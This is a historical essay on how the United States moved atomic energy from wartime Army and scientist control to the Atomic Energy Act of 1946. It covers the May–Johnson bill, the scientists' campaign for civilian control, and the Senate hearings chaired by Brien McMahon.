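# The Atomic Energy Act of 1946: how Congress debated and legislated control of a dangerous technology

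## Control of the atom before there was a law, 1939–1945

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred control of atomic energy in the United States from the Army to a commission of five civilians. President Harry Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, a year after American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Under the Act, the federal government owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb), private firms needed a licence to enter the field, and nearly all information about atomic energy was secret unless the new commission released it. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American secrecy rules, describes it as the first US statute to set up a programme for restricting information.

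Before the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, no statute dealt with atomic energy. For seven years physicists, then the White House, then the Army had controlled it through private agreement, presidential decisions and wartime powers. Congress replaced those arrangements in 1946 but kept many of their features.

### Fission and fissionable material

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that a neutron striking the nucleus of a uranium atom can split it into two roughly equal pieces. Physicists named this fission. The products weigh slightly less than the original nucleus and neutron, and the missing mass is released as energy. Each fission also releases two or three new neutrons, which can split more nuclei and so sustain a chain reaction. A steady chain reaction produces heat that can drive a power station, but an unchecked one in the right material causes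 an explosion.

Uranium that can sustain a chain reaction is hard to get. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in weight. More than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. About one atom in 140 is uranium-235, which can. The two isotopes are chemically identical and differ in weight by only about one per cent, so separating them means exploiting that difference repeatedly. A single laboratory spectrometer of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a short history from the US Energy Department (Gosling, 2010). British physicists estimated in 1941 that a bomb would take about ten kilograms.

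Plutonium offered another route. In a pile (the early word for a nuclear reactor), blocks of graphite slow the neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 readily enough to keep a chain reaction going even in natural uranium. Uranium-238 absorbs some of the neutrons and turns, by steps, into plutonium, a new element that also fissions and that chemists can separate from the uranium. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago, the first to work, held 400 tons of graphite and 56 tons of uranium metal and oxide, and it ran at half a watt on 2 December 1942.

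Either way, making the material took industry on a huge scale, and a country that had managed it had done most of the work of building a bomb. It had also done much of the work needed for atomic power, because a pile gives off heat while it makes plutonium, and enriched uranium (uranium with a higher share of the 235 isotope) can serve as reactor fuel. Nobody could develop atomic power without also developing the means of making weapons, and this problem was behind much of what Congress later debated.

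### Physicists censor themselves

Physicists were the first to try to control atomic research. The most persistent was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian of physics Spencer Weart reconstructed the story from letters and interviews. In March 1939 Szilard and a few friends in New York proposed that physicists keep submitting fission papers to journals, so that the date of receipt would protect their claim to a discovery, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately.

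Leading British physicists and several American groups agreed. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, and that refusal alone was enough to end the plan. The team doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they could tell, only two refugees backed. They also needed credit for their discoveries so they could raise money for work on nuclear power, and they had seen a news release that wrongly suggested an American group had published first. Joliot cabled in early April that he would publish, and by the end of the month his team's estimate of the number of neutrons per fission was in print. Scientists in Britain and Germany were soon warning their governments about uranium.

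The American government left censorship to the scientists. President Franklin Roosevelt had set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium in October 1939, and Szilard pressed it to act on secrecy. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they felt necessary. They did so, at first one paper at a time. Szilard held back his own calculations for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when asked to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but he eventually agreed. Louis Turner at Princeton held back a paper predicting that uranium-238 would yield a new fissionable element. Then, in June, the *Physical Review* printed a report from Berkeley on the first step of the process Turner had described, and scientists as far away as Britain protested.

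Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned these scattered decisions into a system. He chaired a uranium subcommittee under the National Research Council, a body of scientists outside the government, and persuaded journal editors to send him papers that might be sensitive. He circulated them to the other members and told the editors the outcome. A sensitive paper went to a few researchers who needed it, on the understanding that a journal would later print it with its original date. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the government released in August 1945, called the arrangement "a purely voluntary one". It was still nominally in effect in June 1945, though by then war work had absorbed nearly everyone who might have submitted a paper.

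The best evidence that the censorship mattered is the case of carbon. Fermi's measurement was withheld, and when German physicists made the same measurement later in 1940, they got it wrong. They gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. His caution seems right, since the German effort had many other problems. The censorship was also noticeable from abroad. A Soviet expert saw how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were carrying and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

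No one had clear authority to end the withholding of papers. After the war, when the editor of the *Physical Review* wanted to print withheld papers on plutonium, the physicist Edward Condon agreed that further delay was pointless. But he still wanted to check with every possible authority first because of what he called "spy scare hysteria", according to letters reprinted in APS News (2024).

### From the White House to the Army

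The government first funded uranium research in February 1940, with $6,000 for graphite and uranium oxide. That June Roosevelt placed the work under a new committee of civilian scientists led by Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution. A year later he signed Executive Order 8807, which created the Office of Scientific Research and Development, again under Bush, who now reported directly to the President. On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost. He confined policy to six men: himself, the Vice President, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army's chief of staff George Marshall, Bush, and James Conant, the president of Harvard.

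The Army took over construction of the plants in June 1942. Its Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District by general order in August, and General Leslie Groves took command of the whole effort, the Manhattan Project, in September. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants in December. Gosling puts spending by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion. Congress had never debated whether to build a bomb.

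Congress did vote the money, though few members knew what it was for. At first the War Department drew on funds that Congress had already granted to the Corps of Engineers, and on a budget heading called "Expediting Production". When that was no longer enough, Stimson and Bush told a few congressional leaders about the project, with Marshall joining them for the House meeting. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, counts seven leaders, three in the House and four in the Senate. The House leaders promised to tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question certain items. Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter, later traced $800 million to a 1944 military spending bill. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, she said she had gone back through the floor debates in both chambers and found no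 real argument about what was in the bill.

In February 1945 Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, warned Stimson of "a growing restlessness and impatience among Members of Congress". The project had some 120,000 workers by then, and constituents were passing on rumours of waste. The War Department had already turned away Harry Truman's Senate committee on war spending. Now Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military appropriations, was threatening to demand an investigation. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) recounts telling Engel that the project was the country's most secret and most important, that Bush and other eminent men backed it, and that Stimson had spoken to the Speaker. He cited no law that allowed the department to refuse. He recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, in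 the hope that it would satisfy him "for the time being".

Secrecy inside the project relied on compartmentalisation, which meant that people received only the information their jobs required. Groves split orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that none of them could guess the purpose. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* traces compartmentalisation to Bush's civilian committee, which adopted it in 1940 to convince the armed services that academics could keep a secret, although Groves usually gets the credit or blame.

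Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that secrecy rules had kept American scientists from learning, for most of a year, that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. Without the rules, he thought, the bomb would probably have been ready before the invasion of Europe. Szilard had resented the rules, and his claim cannot be tested. Secrecy more clearly helped Groves by letting him make decisions, in Gosling's words, "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations".

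### What depended on the war

Some of these controls could continue after the war. The government owned the plants and the material in them, the Army still ran the plants, and the Manhattan District issued a new security manual in November 1945.

Most of the rest depended on the war. The First War Powers Act of December 1941 let the President move functions from one agency to another, and let departments sign contracts outside the usual rules, but only until six months after the war ended. The "Expediting Production" money was for munitions. Physicists had accepted censorship because they were afraid of Germany, and the congressional leaders had vouched for items they could not explain because Stimson and Marshall told them the war required it. In 1950 the Secretary of the Air Force asked Kenneth Nichols, who had been Groves's deputy, about developing guided missiles in the same way. Nichols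 replied that the necessary secrecy was impossible to establish: "You can only do it in time of war." The Army's rules also bound only its own staff and contractors, so once wartime controls on materials lapsed, no law would stop a private company from building a pile.

Closing that gap required a statute. An executive order, such as the one that created Bush's office, is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. It must rest on a power that the Constitution or an existing law already gives him, and the next President can withdraw it. A statute is a law that Congress passes. It can bind private citizens and companies, create crimes and set up permanent agencies, and it stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

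To make a law, a member of Congress introduces a bill in the House of Representatives or the Senate, and the presiding officer refers it to a committee. The committee can hold hearings, where witnesses testify, and can rewrite the text before sending it to the full chamber. It can also let the bill die, so the choice of committee may matter a good deal. The full chamber debates, amends and votes on the bill, and then the other chamber does the same. If the two pass different versions, a conference committee with members from both writes a single text, and each chamber votes on it. The President then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

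### A draft law before Hiroshima

Bush and Conant expected the Soviet Union to be able to build a bomb within three or four years, and they wanted a plan for after the war. OSTI's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* recounts that in early May 1945 Stimson, with Truman's approval, formed a committee of top officials and scientific administrators. He called it the Interim Committee because it was to last only until a more formal body replaced it. Historians mostly discuss its advice on using the bomb against Japan, but its official task, which the Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes, also covered post-war research and controls and the "legislation necessary to effectuate them".

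The committee relied on two War Department lawyers for the legislation, Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, a Baltimore attorney. Accounts differ on who wrote the first version. In one, an assistant to Bush and Conant drafted it as early as July 1944, while Groves's chief security officer later said that he had drafted it in Groves's office. A draft existed by 19 July 1945, three days after the first test explosion in New Mexico. The minutes of the Interim Committee (1945) for that day show four of its members working through the draft with Groves, Royall, Marbury and two lieutenants from the Manhattan District, and already disagreeing over seats for military officers. No one from Congress or the project's laboratories was present.

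Truman announced the bomb on 6 August, and many of the project's employees learned from the radio what they had been working on. Six days later the government released Smyth's report, which outlined the physics, the methods of making uranium-235 and plutonium, and the history of the project, including the size of its early contracts. The report left out how to build a bomb. Members of Congress now knew roughly what they had been paying for, but not how many bombs the country had or how fast it could make more, and they had not seen the draft bill.

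That draft reached Truman through the State Department shortly after the armistice, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Congress did not wait for it. The Evening Post's *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945), a dispatch from Washington dated 7 September, reports that Truman had promised recommendations at a later date and that two senators were already acting. Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, wanted six senators and six representatives to investigate the development and control of the bomb. Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat in his first year in the Senate, had introduced a bill to put atomic energy under federal control and ban its private exploitation. This bill preceded the one that became the Act.

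## The War Department's bill and the scientists' revolt, autumn 1945

General Groves assumed that Congress would accept the Army's recommendations for atomic energy largely unchanged, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog about nuclear secrecy. He had some reason to think so, because in early October 1945 the President had just asked Congress to act quickly, Bush and Conant supported the War Department's bill, and one of its two sponsors chaired the House committee that would consider it. But by the end of the year the bill had no real chance of passing.

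### From the Bush–Conant plan to the May–Johnson bill

In July 1944 Bush, Conant and Irvin Stewart, Bush's deputy at the Office of Scientific Research and Development, wrote a proposal for a law to control nuclear energy. According to Surf Wiki's *Interim Committee*, Conant presented it to the committee on 9 July 1945. George Harrison, the committee's acting chairman, then brought in the lawyers Royall and Marbury to write a bill.

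Historians disagree about how much of the bill was Bush and Conant's work and how much was the Army's. *Liminal 1946* describes military lawyers writing the bill with Bush and Conant's help. According to an encyclopedia article, *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the legislation followed Bush and Conant's proposal, though the organisation it would have set up copied the structure of the Manhattan Project. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* credits the Army only with approving the bill and helping to draft it. Stephanie Hinnershitz, in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, puts the most emphasis on the Army, writing that Royall and Marbury worked with the Interim Committee to secure military control that would last long after the war.

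The Interim Committee's minutes for 19 July 1945 record a disagreement over whether military officers should sit on the proposed atomic energy commission. Royall and Marbury's draft bill gave four of the nine seats to officers, two from the Army and two from the Navy. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians. Royall argued that most of the field was military and that Congress would probably act faster if the membership reflected this. Harrison thought the Military Board already in the draft would protect the services well enough if the President could also transfer the whole field to them in a war or threatened emergency. Groves would have accepted a rule that some members must have military experience, without sitting as representatives of the Army or Navy.

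Bush and Conant also thought the draft gave the commission too much power over science. Conant wanted a measurable limit below which university laboratories could use fissionable material and run experiments freely. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested basing the limit on the energy released. Bush found the censorship provisions too broad, and wanted the law to allow any publication that did not endanger national security. He also wanted the bill to state that the commission would normally leave basic research to the universities. The committee mostly agreed, and asked the two lieutenants from the Manhattan District to redraft the bill. Army lawyers thus wrote the text, working from a civilian plan and many civilian corrections.

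In his message to Congress on 3 October (Truman Library, 1945), Truman urged haste because many of the people who ran the plants and understood the science were preparing to return to their old jobs, largely because they did not know what national policy would be. He asked for an Atomic Energy Commission, appointed by him and confirmed by the Senate, to take over all the government's plants, stockpiles and ore deposits. The commission could buy more ore and land at a fair price, by compulsion if necessary, and could buy property abroad. Producing, using, importing or exporting the materials would be illegal except on the commission's terms. Truman conceded that these measures might seem "drastic and far reaching", and he wanted the commission to interfere as little as possible with private research and enterprise.

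He also announced talks with Britain and Canada, and later with other countries, on international control. The message left out how many commissioners there would be, whether they would work full time, and whether officers could serve. It did not name a bill, although everyone knew which one the administration had in mind.

Edwin Johnson, a Colorado Democrat, introduced that bill in the Senate the same day. The Congressional Record (1945) lists thirteen new Senate bills for 3 October, twelve of which went to committees. The Senate ordered Johnson's, S. 1463, to "lie on the table", which meant that no committee had it or could hold hearings on it. The House version, H.R. 4280, went to the Military Affairs Committee, whose chairman, Andrew May of Kentucky, was the bill's other sponsor.

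### What the bill provided

Under the May–Johnson bill, nine part-time commissioners would set policy, and a full-time administrator and a deputy would run the organisation. The Interim Committee had wanted to pay the commissioners by the day because it thought salaried posts would be more exposed to political pressure. In July, Groves had asked that the administrator follow the commission's general rules without needing its approval for individual decisions.

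The bill no longer reserved seats for officers, but serving officers could still be commissioners. Hinnershitz describes the administrator's and deputy's posts as civilian, though officers could fill them in certain circumstances, for example if the President declared a security threat. The administrator also had to keep the deputy fully informed. *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports that this clause made people suspect a plan to give the administrator's post to the Army and the deputy's to the Navy.

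The commission would have had sole custody of raw materials, plants, equipment, patents and technical information connected with fissionable material, along with the contracts for producing it. Since the government already owned nearly all of these, much of this was a transfer between parts of the government. The commission would also have had a new power over everyone outside the government. A company or university would have needed its permission to work with fissionable material, under conditions the commission set.

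The commission would also write its own security rules, and breaking them would be a crime. Gosling gives the maximum penalty as ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, while the National WWII Museum gives the same fine but five years in prison. Hinnershitz writes that anyone in a laboratory who shared any atomic information would have faced these penalties. Truman's outline was narrower. It attached penalties to breaches of the commission's regulations, so a person's risk would have depended on what those regulations covered. A physicist reading the bill in October 1945 could not know that in advance and had only the Army's wartime rules to judge by.

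The President would appoint the commissioners, but the bill limited his power to remove them. The scientists later made a good deal of this.

### The case for the bill

May's committee opened its hearing on 9 October and planned to finish in one day. Groves, Bush and Conant were the main witnesses. They argued, in Gosling's summary, that the commission needed sweeping powers because only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power.

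Atomic power and atomic weapons used the same materials, so a law that regulated only weapons would have left the means of making them in private hands. Few of the bill's opponents disputed this, and the Act that passed was based on the same reasoning.

Bush also said that he understood the urge to prevent wars, but that in a "nationalistic world" every people would try to catch up in anything as powerful as atomic energy, and the United States had to be strong in the meantime. Isaiah Bowman, a geographer and the president of Johns Hopkins University, argued that only the military phase of the war had ended and that the country still had to be prepared in "a world not yet gentled to the ways of peace".

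Bush had privately wanted an all-civilian commission and looser censorship. He may have felt that the redrafting had met enough of his objections, or that passing a flawed law soon was better than waiting for a good one. His public support made it look as if the scientists wanted the bill.

Some of the most eminent scientists accepted the bill. Gosling names Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley; Enrico Fermi; and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Oppenheimer had some misgivings. All three belonged to the panel of scientists that advised the Interim Committee, and so had been closer than most of their colleagues to the officials who planned the bill. Their acceptance is evidence that the bill was not plainly unworkable for science, but weaker evidence of how its rules would have affected junior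 researchers, who would have had much less say in how the commission applied them.

### The objections from Chicago and Oak Ridge

The opposition was strongest at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Fermi had built his pile, and at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the plants separated uranium-235. Szilard, the chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called the one-day hearing a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Szilard and others went to Washington to meet sympathetic representatives, and under pressure May agreed to a second day, 18 October. The House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy* (1945), the printed record of both days, is 141 pages long.

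On the second day Szilard and Herbert Anderson, a physicist from the Chicago laboratory, testified that the bill was too strict and would keep young scientists out of the field. Szilard also gave the committee a petition from the scientists' associations at Chicago and Oak Ridge. The petition was more about accountability than about the Army. The associations argued that neither the commission nor the administrator would answer to the President or anyone else for their policies, and that both would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review" because their own security rules could hide what they had done.

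This was a serious objection, and an official had recently raised a version of it inside the government. *The Postwar Organization of Science*, a chapter in a history of the National Academy of Sciences, describes how the War and Navy Departments had asked the academy, a private body, to run a board for weapons research. In March 1945 Harold Smith, the Director of the Bureau of the Budget, warned Roosevelt that the board would not be responsible to any part of the government. He argued that research on weapons of war belonged with "an agency responsible to the Commander-in-Chief". Roosevelt forbade the two departments to transfer money to the board. May introduced a bill the next month to fund the board directly, and the Army supported him. The atomic commission would at least have been a government agency, but it would have controlled a far more dangerous weapon, and the President would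 have had limited power over the people in charge.

Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other laboratories also complained about the bill's statement of purpose. It directed the commission to promote the general welfare and the advancement of science, but the commission's powers were "broad and undefined" and the bill provided no means of enforcing either aim, so the commission could have worked only on bombs without breaking any rule.

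The scientists' most personal objection was to secrecy. Gosling explains that they had put up with the Army's controls during the war but thought them unacceptable in peacetime, when scientists should again be free to exchange results. Time reported that many of them thought the bill reflected an Army view of the atom as mainly a weapon, whereas they saw it as a frontier of knowledge. Some also feared that if the United States proposed international control while keeping its own atomic research under military secrecy, other governments might reasonably doubt the proposal. Urey wanted a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons, and a domestic law built around secret weapons work would have done little to help achieve one.

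The scientists did not reject every control, however. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* suggests that the war had made peacetime restrictions seem less strange to them. Many of them, including Szilard, had censored themselves before the Army was involved. They disputed who would make the rules, how far the rules would reach and what the penalties would be for breaking them.

### How the scientists organised

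Few Americans had seen scientists lobby before. Time's *The Guilty Men* described them leaving their laboratories to confer in private, write to members of Congress and appeal to the press. Some scientists thought nationalising atomic research would be a fatal mistake, and some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a confrontation.

The movement grew out of groups that scientists had formed at the separate sites, such as the Atomic Scientists of Chicago and the Association of Oak Ridge Scientists. In November 1945 these groups joined to form the Federation of Atomic Scientists, with a small office in Washington and one secretary. By January 1946 they had expanded into the Federation of American Scientists, according to *Scientists and public issues* (1982), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* lists its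 early aims as international control of atomic energy, its peaceful use, public support for science, and the freedom of scientists. The domestic bill, which Congress was about to vote on, was therefore only part of what its members cared about.

Few members of Congress had any background in physics, which gave the scientists an advantage that most new lobbies lack. The scientists could explain what a chain reaction was, and because they had built the weapon, nobody could call them ignorant of the danger. Helen Gahagan Douglas, a California Democrat in the House, took up their demand for more time. She said that the bill affected relations with every country in the world and that "the American people must know more before their representatives act".

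Civic organisations with no previous interest in physics brought the scientists' campaign to a much larger public. According to the National WWII Museum, the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau, a national veterans' organisation and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, one of the two main trade union federations, all backed civilian control. Supporters later set up an Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy to coordinate the campaign. As its name shows, the argument had narrowed. The Chicago and Oak Ridge petition had complained about accountability, vague powers and secrecy, but a women's club or a farmers' meeting could take up civilian control without knowing administrative law.

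### Was it a military bill?

The slogan implied that May–Johnson was a military bill. The bill's defenders could reply that it transferred the plants from the Army to a new commission, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. It reserved no seats for military officers. Hinnershitz describes the Interim Committee as made up largely of military officials, which would support calling the bill military, but the four members who met on 19 July were all civilians.

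Even so, the bill left the Army several ways to keep control, the most important of which was the administrator's job. The part-time commissioners could approve a budget or a general policy, but a full-time administrator would hire the staff, place the contracts, apply the security rules and decide what to bring to the commission. If an officer held the post, with another officer as deputy and several more on the commission, the Army and Navy could have run atomic energy much as Groves had. The administrator would also have inherited the Manhattan District's staff and habits.

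The security rules would have made the arrangement hard to challenge, because members of Congress or journalists who suspected that the commission was neglecting power stations in favour of bombs would have had to get the evidence from the commission itself. A President who disagreed with the commission's policy would also have had trouble replacing its members.

The bill permitted military control but did not require it. With civilians in the main posts, it could have produced a civilian agency, though an unusually secretive and independent one. The outcome would have depended on appointments that nobody had yet made, which did little to reassure people who had just spent three years working under Groves.

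Some of the provisions that most alarmed the critics also had civilian origins. Bush had long argued that government research should be free from political pressure. He wanted Congress to fund research agencies directly, and he did not want any body with other duties to direct their work. *The Postwar Organization of Science* reports that he and his colleagues tried to build the atomic commission on these principles. There was also a civilian argument for part-time commissioners, which was that eminent people could serve without leaving their careers. Groves made the same argument in 1946, when he objected to the full-time commissioners in McMahon's bill. Bush wanted the commission to be independent of the President to protect it from politicians, but the same independence would have protected the Army if an officer had run the commission.

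Even if the bill had banned officers altogether, nine part-time civilians would still have controlled the country's most powerful weapon with little accountability. They could have kept their decisions secret, and the President could not easily have dismissed them. On this point, the scientists' petition was a better criticism of the bill than the slogan that defeated it.

Royall had argued for letting military officers serve on the commission partly because he thought Congress would then move faster, but their eligibility became one of the main reasons it slowed down.

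### How the bill failed

Vandenberg, not the scientists, was the first to hold up Johnson's bill. He was still pressing for his joint committee and used a parliamentary manoeuvre in the Senate to delay the bill. His proposed committee never came about, but the delay gave the bill's opponents time to organise. It also gave McMahon time to persuade the Senate to create a special committee with himself as chairman. According to *Liminal 1946*, he saw a chance to make atomic energy his own issue.

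May's House Military Affairs Committee had the votes to act, but it received so many protests from scientists that it began to overhaul the bill. It sent the revised version, H.R. 4566, to the full House about a month after the first hearing. Some members attached minority views to the committee's accompanying report, *Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945). Time's *Hold That Monster* considered the bill certain to fail in that form and added that Congress did not know what to try next. The House never voted on the bill, contrary to Hinnershitz's statement that it sailed through the chamber.

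Truman's change of mind is harder to date. Gosling places it in late 1945, when support for the bill was already falling, which makes Truman appear to have followed others in turning against it. Hinnershitz gives more weight to an analysis by John Snyder, director of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, the White House agency in charge of the return to a peacetime economy. Snyder criticised the bill for not emphasising research into peaceful uses, and argued that a good law would draw on scientific ideas and expertise.

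The two explanations are compatible. Truman had asked for a law quickly, and the bill was no longer a quick way to get one. Snyder's analysis also gave him substantive reasons to drop it. The sources disagree about whether the bill had been cleared within the government. Gosling says that the affected agencies had approved it before Truman recommended it, while Hinnershitz says that neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other department had cleared it. If the agencies did review it, they cannot have been very thorough, because Snyder, one of the President's own advisers, found basic faults in it within weeks.

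Truman could abandon the bill with little political damage because he had never publicly endorsed its most disputed clauses. By 1 February 1946 he wanted a small commission whose members worked full time, nearly the opposite of the May–Johnson design. In his letter to McMahon that day, Truman (1946) still referred to his message of 3 October as the start of his policy.

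## The Senate's hearings and the McMahon bill, November 1945 to February 1946

In October 1945 no Senate committee had charge of atomic energy. Johnson's copy of the War Department's bill still lay on the table, and Vandenberg's proposed joint committee needed the consent of both chambers, which it never got. McMahon proposed a committee of senators only, which the Senate could create by its own vote, and it did so on 22 October in Senate Resolution 179. By custom the senator who proposes a special committee becomes its chairman, so McMahon got the post in his first year in the Senate, long before seniority would have given him one like it.

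### The committee and its teachers

The resolution called for a full and continuing study of the development, use and control of atomic energy. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) lists eleven committee members: McMahon and five other Democrats (Richard Russell, Edwin Johnson, Tom Connally, Harry Byrd and Millard Tydings), and five Republicans (Arthur Vandenberg, Warren Austin, Eugene Millikin, Bourke Hickenlooper and Thomas Hart). The others were not obvious allies for McMahon, the chairman. Johnson had sponsored the War Department's bill, Vandenberg had wanted a different committee, and Hart was a retired admiral.

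McMahon had more say over the staff. His scientific adviser, Edward Condon, was a physicist who had resigned from Los Alamos in 1943 after only a few weeks, largely because of Groves's security rules. James Newman, who acted as the committee's counsel, was a lawyer and the co-author of a popular book on mathematics. He was a critic of the Army's May–Johnson bill and came from the office of John Snyder, the White House official who had also found fault with it. Both men sat in on the hearings, and the senators learned about the atom from Condon and about the law from Newman.

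Condon tutored the members in nuclear physics, and the Army taught them too. Before Groves testified in late November, senators had toured the plants in Tennessee, where he showed them the steps in processing the material. Johnson described a demonstration from the trip in which radiation detectors within twelve feet of an intense source registered nothing because a concrete wall was in the way. Someone then borrowed a dime from Hickenlooper and put it in the machine to make it radioactive. A detector "went completely crazy" when the dime came near it. Johnson concluded that a country could easily hide atomic work from inspectors.

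The lessons had taught the senators only a limited amount by then. Connally asked Groves whether a bomb released more energy than its makers had put in. Groves said that a proper answer would involve Einstein's theories, which he would have trouble explaining, and mentioned the equivalence of mass and energy. Connally replied, "That explains the whole thing to me, General."

### What the witnesses told them

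The hearings opened on 27 November and ran almost daily until 20 December. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the sessions lasted five months in all, including those on the bill itself. In a Gallup poll that Time reported before the hearings began, 71 per cent of Americans opposed giving control of the bomb to the United Nations, but 65 per cent were sure that the United States could not keep the secret.

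Groves testified on 28 and 29 November. According to the committee's printed record, he wanted a special commission with complete authority over the field, "subject only to the approval of Congress and the President". This partly addressed the complaint from Chicago and Oak Ridge that the May–Johnson commission would answer to no one. He also wanted a decision soon, because he was losing staff at Los Alamos, where families needed proper housing, and the project was funded by war appropriations that would run out on 1 July. He had prepared no budget for the following year because he had hoped another agency would be in charge by then.

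Groves's most useful evidence for the future law concerned fissionable material. Vandenberg asked whether a country could develop atomic energy faithfully for peaceful purposes and still be ready to turn it into a weapon almost at once. Groves said that it could. He explained that making fissionable material had been the hard part of the wartime project and building the bomb had been easier, so "you cannot separate the peace and the war". Tydings concluded that once many countries had plants to run ships and power stations, they would be a short step from bombs, and Groves agreed. The same reasoning applied to private companies in the United States. When Connally asked whether the government should keep the whole enterprise, Groves said that industry should have no rights in it except those that the government could grant without harm to the country.

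Senators also wanted to know whether international inspection could work, since that would affect how long any domestic law had to last. Groves thought that inspectors would need to enter any factory or private house without warning, and that even then he could hide material from them behind shielding. But he also told Millikin that the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, had needed more than 10,000 subcontractors, and that the United States would notice a country trying to recruit scientists and buy special machinery abroad. Together, his answers suggest that a country could easily hide a few pounds of plutonium but not the industry that makes it. Harold Urey, who testified after Groves, thought that inspection could be effective, according to Time's *The Atomic Age*.

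How long the American lead would last mattered even more, because secrecy was worth most if it could buy many years. Groves estimated that another country would need fifteen to twenty years if it worked in complete secrecy, or five to seven with open help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland. McMahon pressed him on this:

- He asked whether the figure was a guess. Groves said that it was, though he had a better basis for guessing than anyone else.
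- He asked whether the guess was worth less for countries about which the Army knew little. Groves said that this followed naturally.
- He pointed out that the project's scientists had other estimates. Groves answered that some did and some did not, depending on how well they knew the industrial problems.

The scientists' estimate was closer. On 10 December, a conference in Denver that included Arthur Compton, a leading physicist on the bomb project, concluded that other nations would have the bomb in three to five years no matter what the United States kept secret. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, less than four years later, with some help from spies. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate at General Electric, had also told the committee that secrecy would not protect the country. Time reports that he pointed to the programmes Britain and the Soviet Union had already announced.

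Szilard testified on the day of the Denver statement. His claim that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb was the most damaging thing any witness said about the Army's methods. *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, Leviero's report in the *New York Times*, gives his reasoning. Szilard said the Americans could have realised by the autumn of 1940 that enough uranium-235 was within reach, but the rules kept them from putting "2 and 2" together. British scientists, who were free to talk to one another, worked it out and told Washington in the middle of 1941. When Johnson asked how much time had been lost, Szilard replied that his "best guess" was that the bomb could have been ready by about the spring of 1944.

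The press treated the testimony as an attack on the Army, and an Associated Press report ran under a headline about "unnecessary Army secrecy". But the failure that Szilard dated to 1940 and 1941 came before the Army ran the project, when Bush's civilian committee was making the rules. It was better evidence against compartmentalisation than against the Army, and a law that only replaced officers with civilians would not have prevented it. Szilard's other example did come from the Army's time in charge. He said security rules had stopped Americans from discussing plutonium production with their Canadian colleagues, who then developed a better process on their own.

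### The struggle for information

An Army captain took notes throughout Szilard's testimony. McMahon eventually advised him to get a transcript and give it to Groves, who might want to reply. The Army, on which the committee depended for most of the information it needed, could also follow everything the committee learned.

In open session, Groves declined to state the temperature of the explosion, to discuss supplies of raw material, or to explain why a country that knew the best process would take longer if it built only that one. He would not say whether the United States had an agreement on atomic research with any other country. He then warned the reporters behind him not to read anything into his refusals. He said he would neither confirm nor deny, and that declining to answer "does not really mean I know the answer".

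Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret agreement on sharing atomic work at Quebec in August 1943, and in 1944 their governments agreed to buy up uranium and thorium together. Congress learned of the Quebec agreement only in 1947, so the senators wrote a law about sharing atomic information without knowing what the United States had already promised.

Groves usually offered to continue in closed session, so the printed hearings are better evidence of what he kept from the public than of what he kept from the senators. At times he was fairly forthcoming. He explained that putting more material into a bomb does not make it proportionally stronger, because the explosion blows the material apart before all of it can react. He also gave the committee an itemised account of spending, including about $545 million for the gaseous diffusion plant, $350 million each for the electromagnetic plant and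 Hanford, and $60 million for Los Alamos. Nine months earlier, the War Department had been trying to satisfy Congressman Engel with figures for land, housing and roads.

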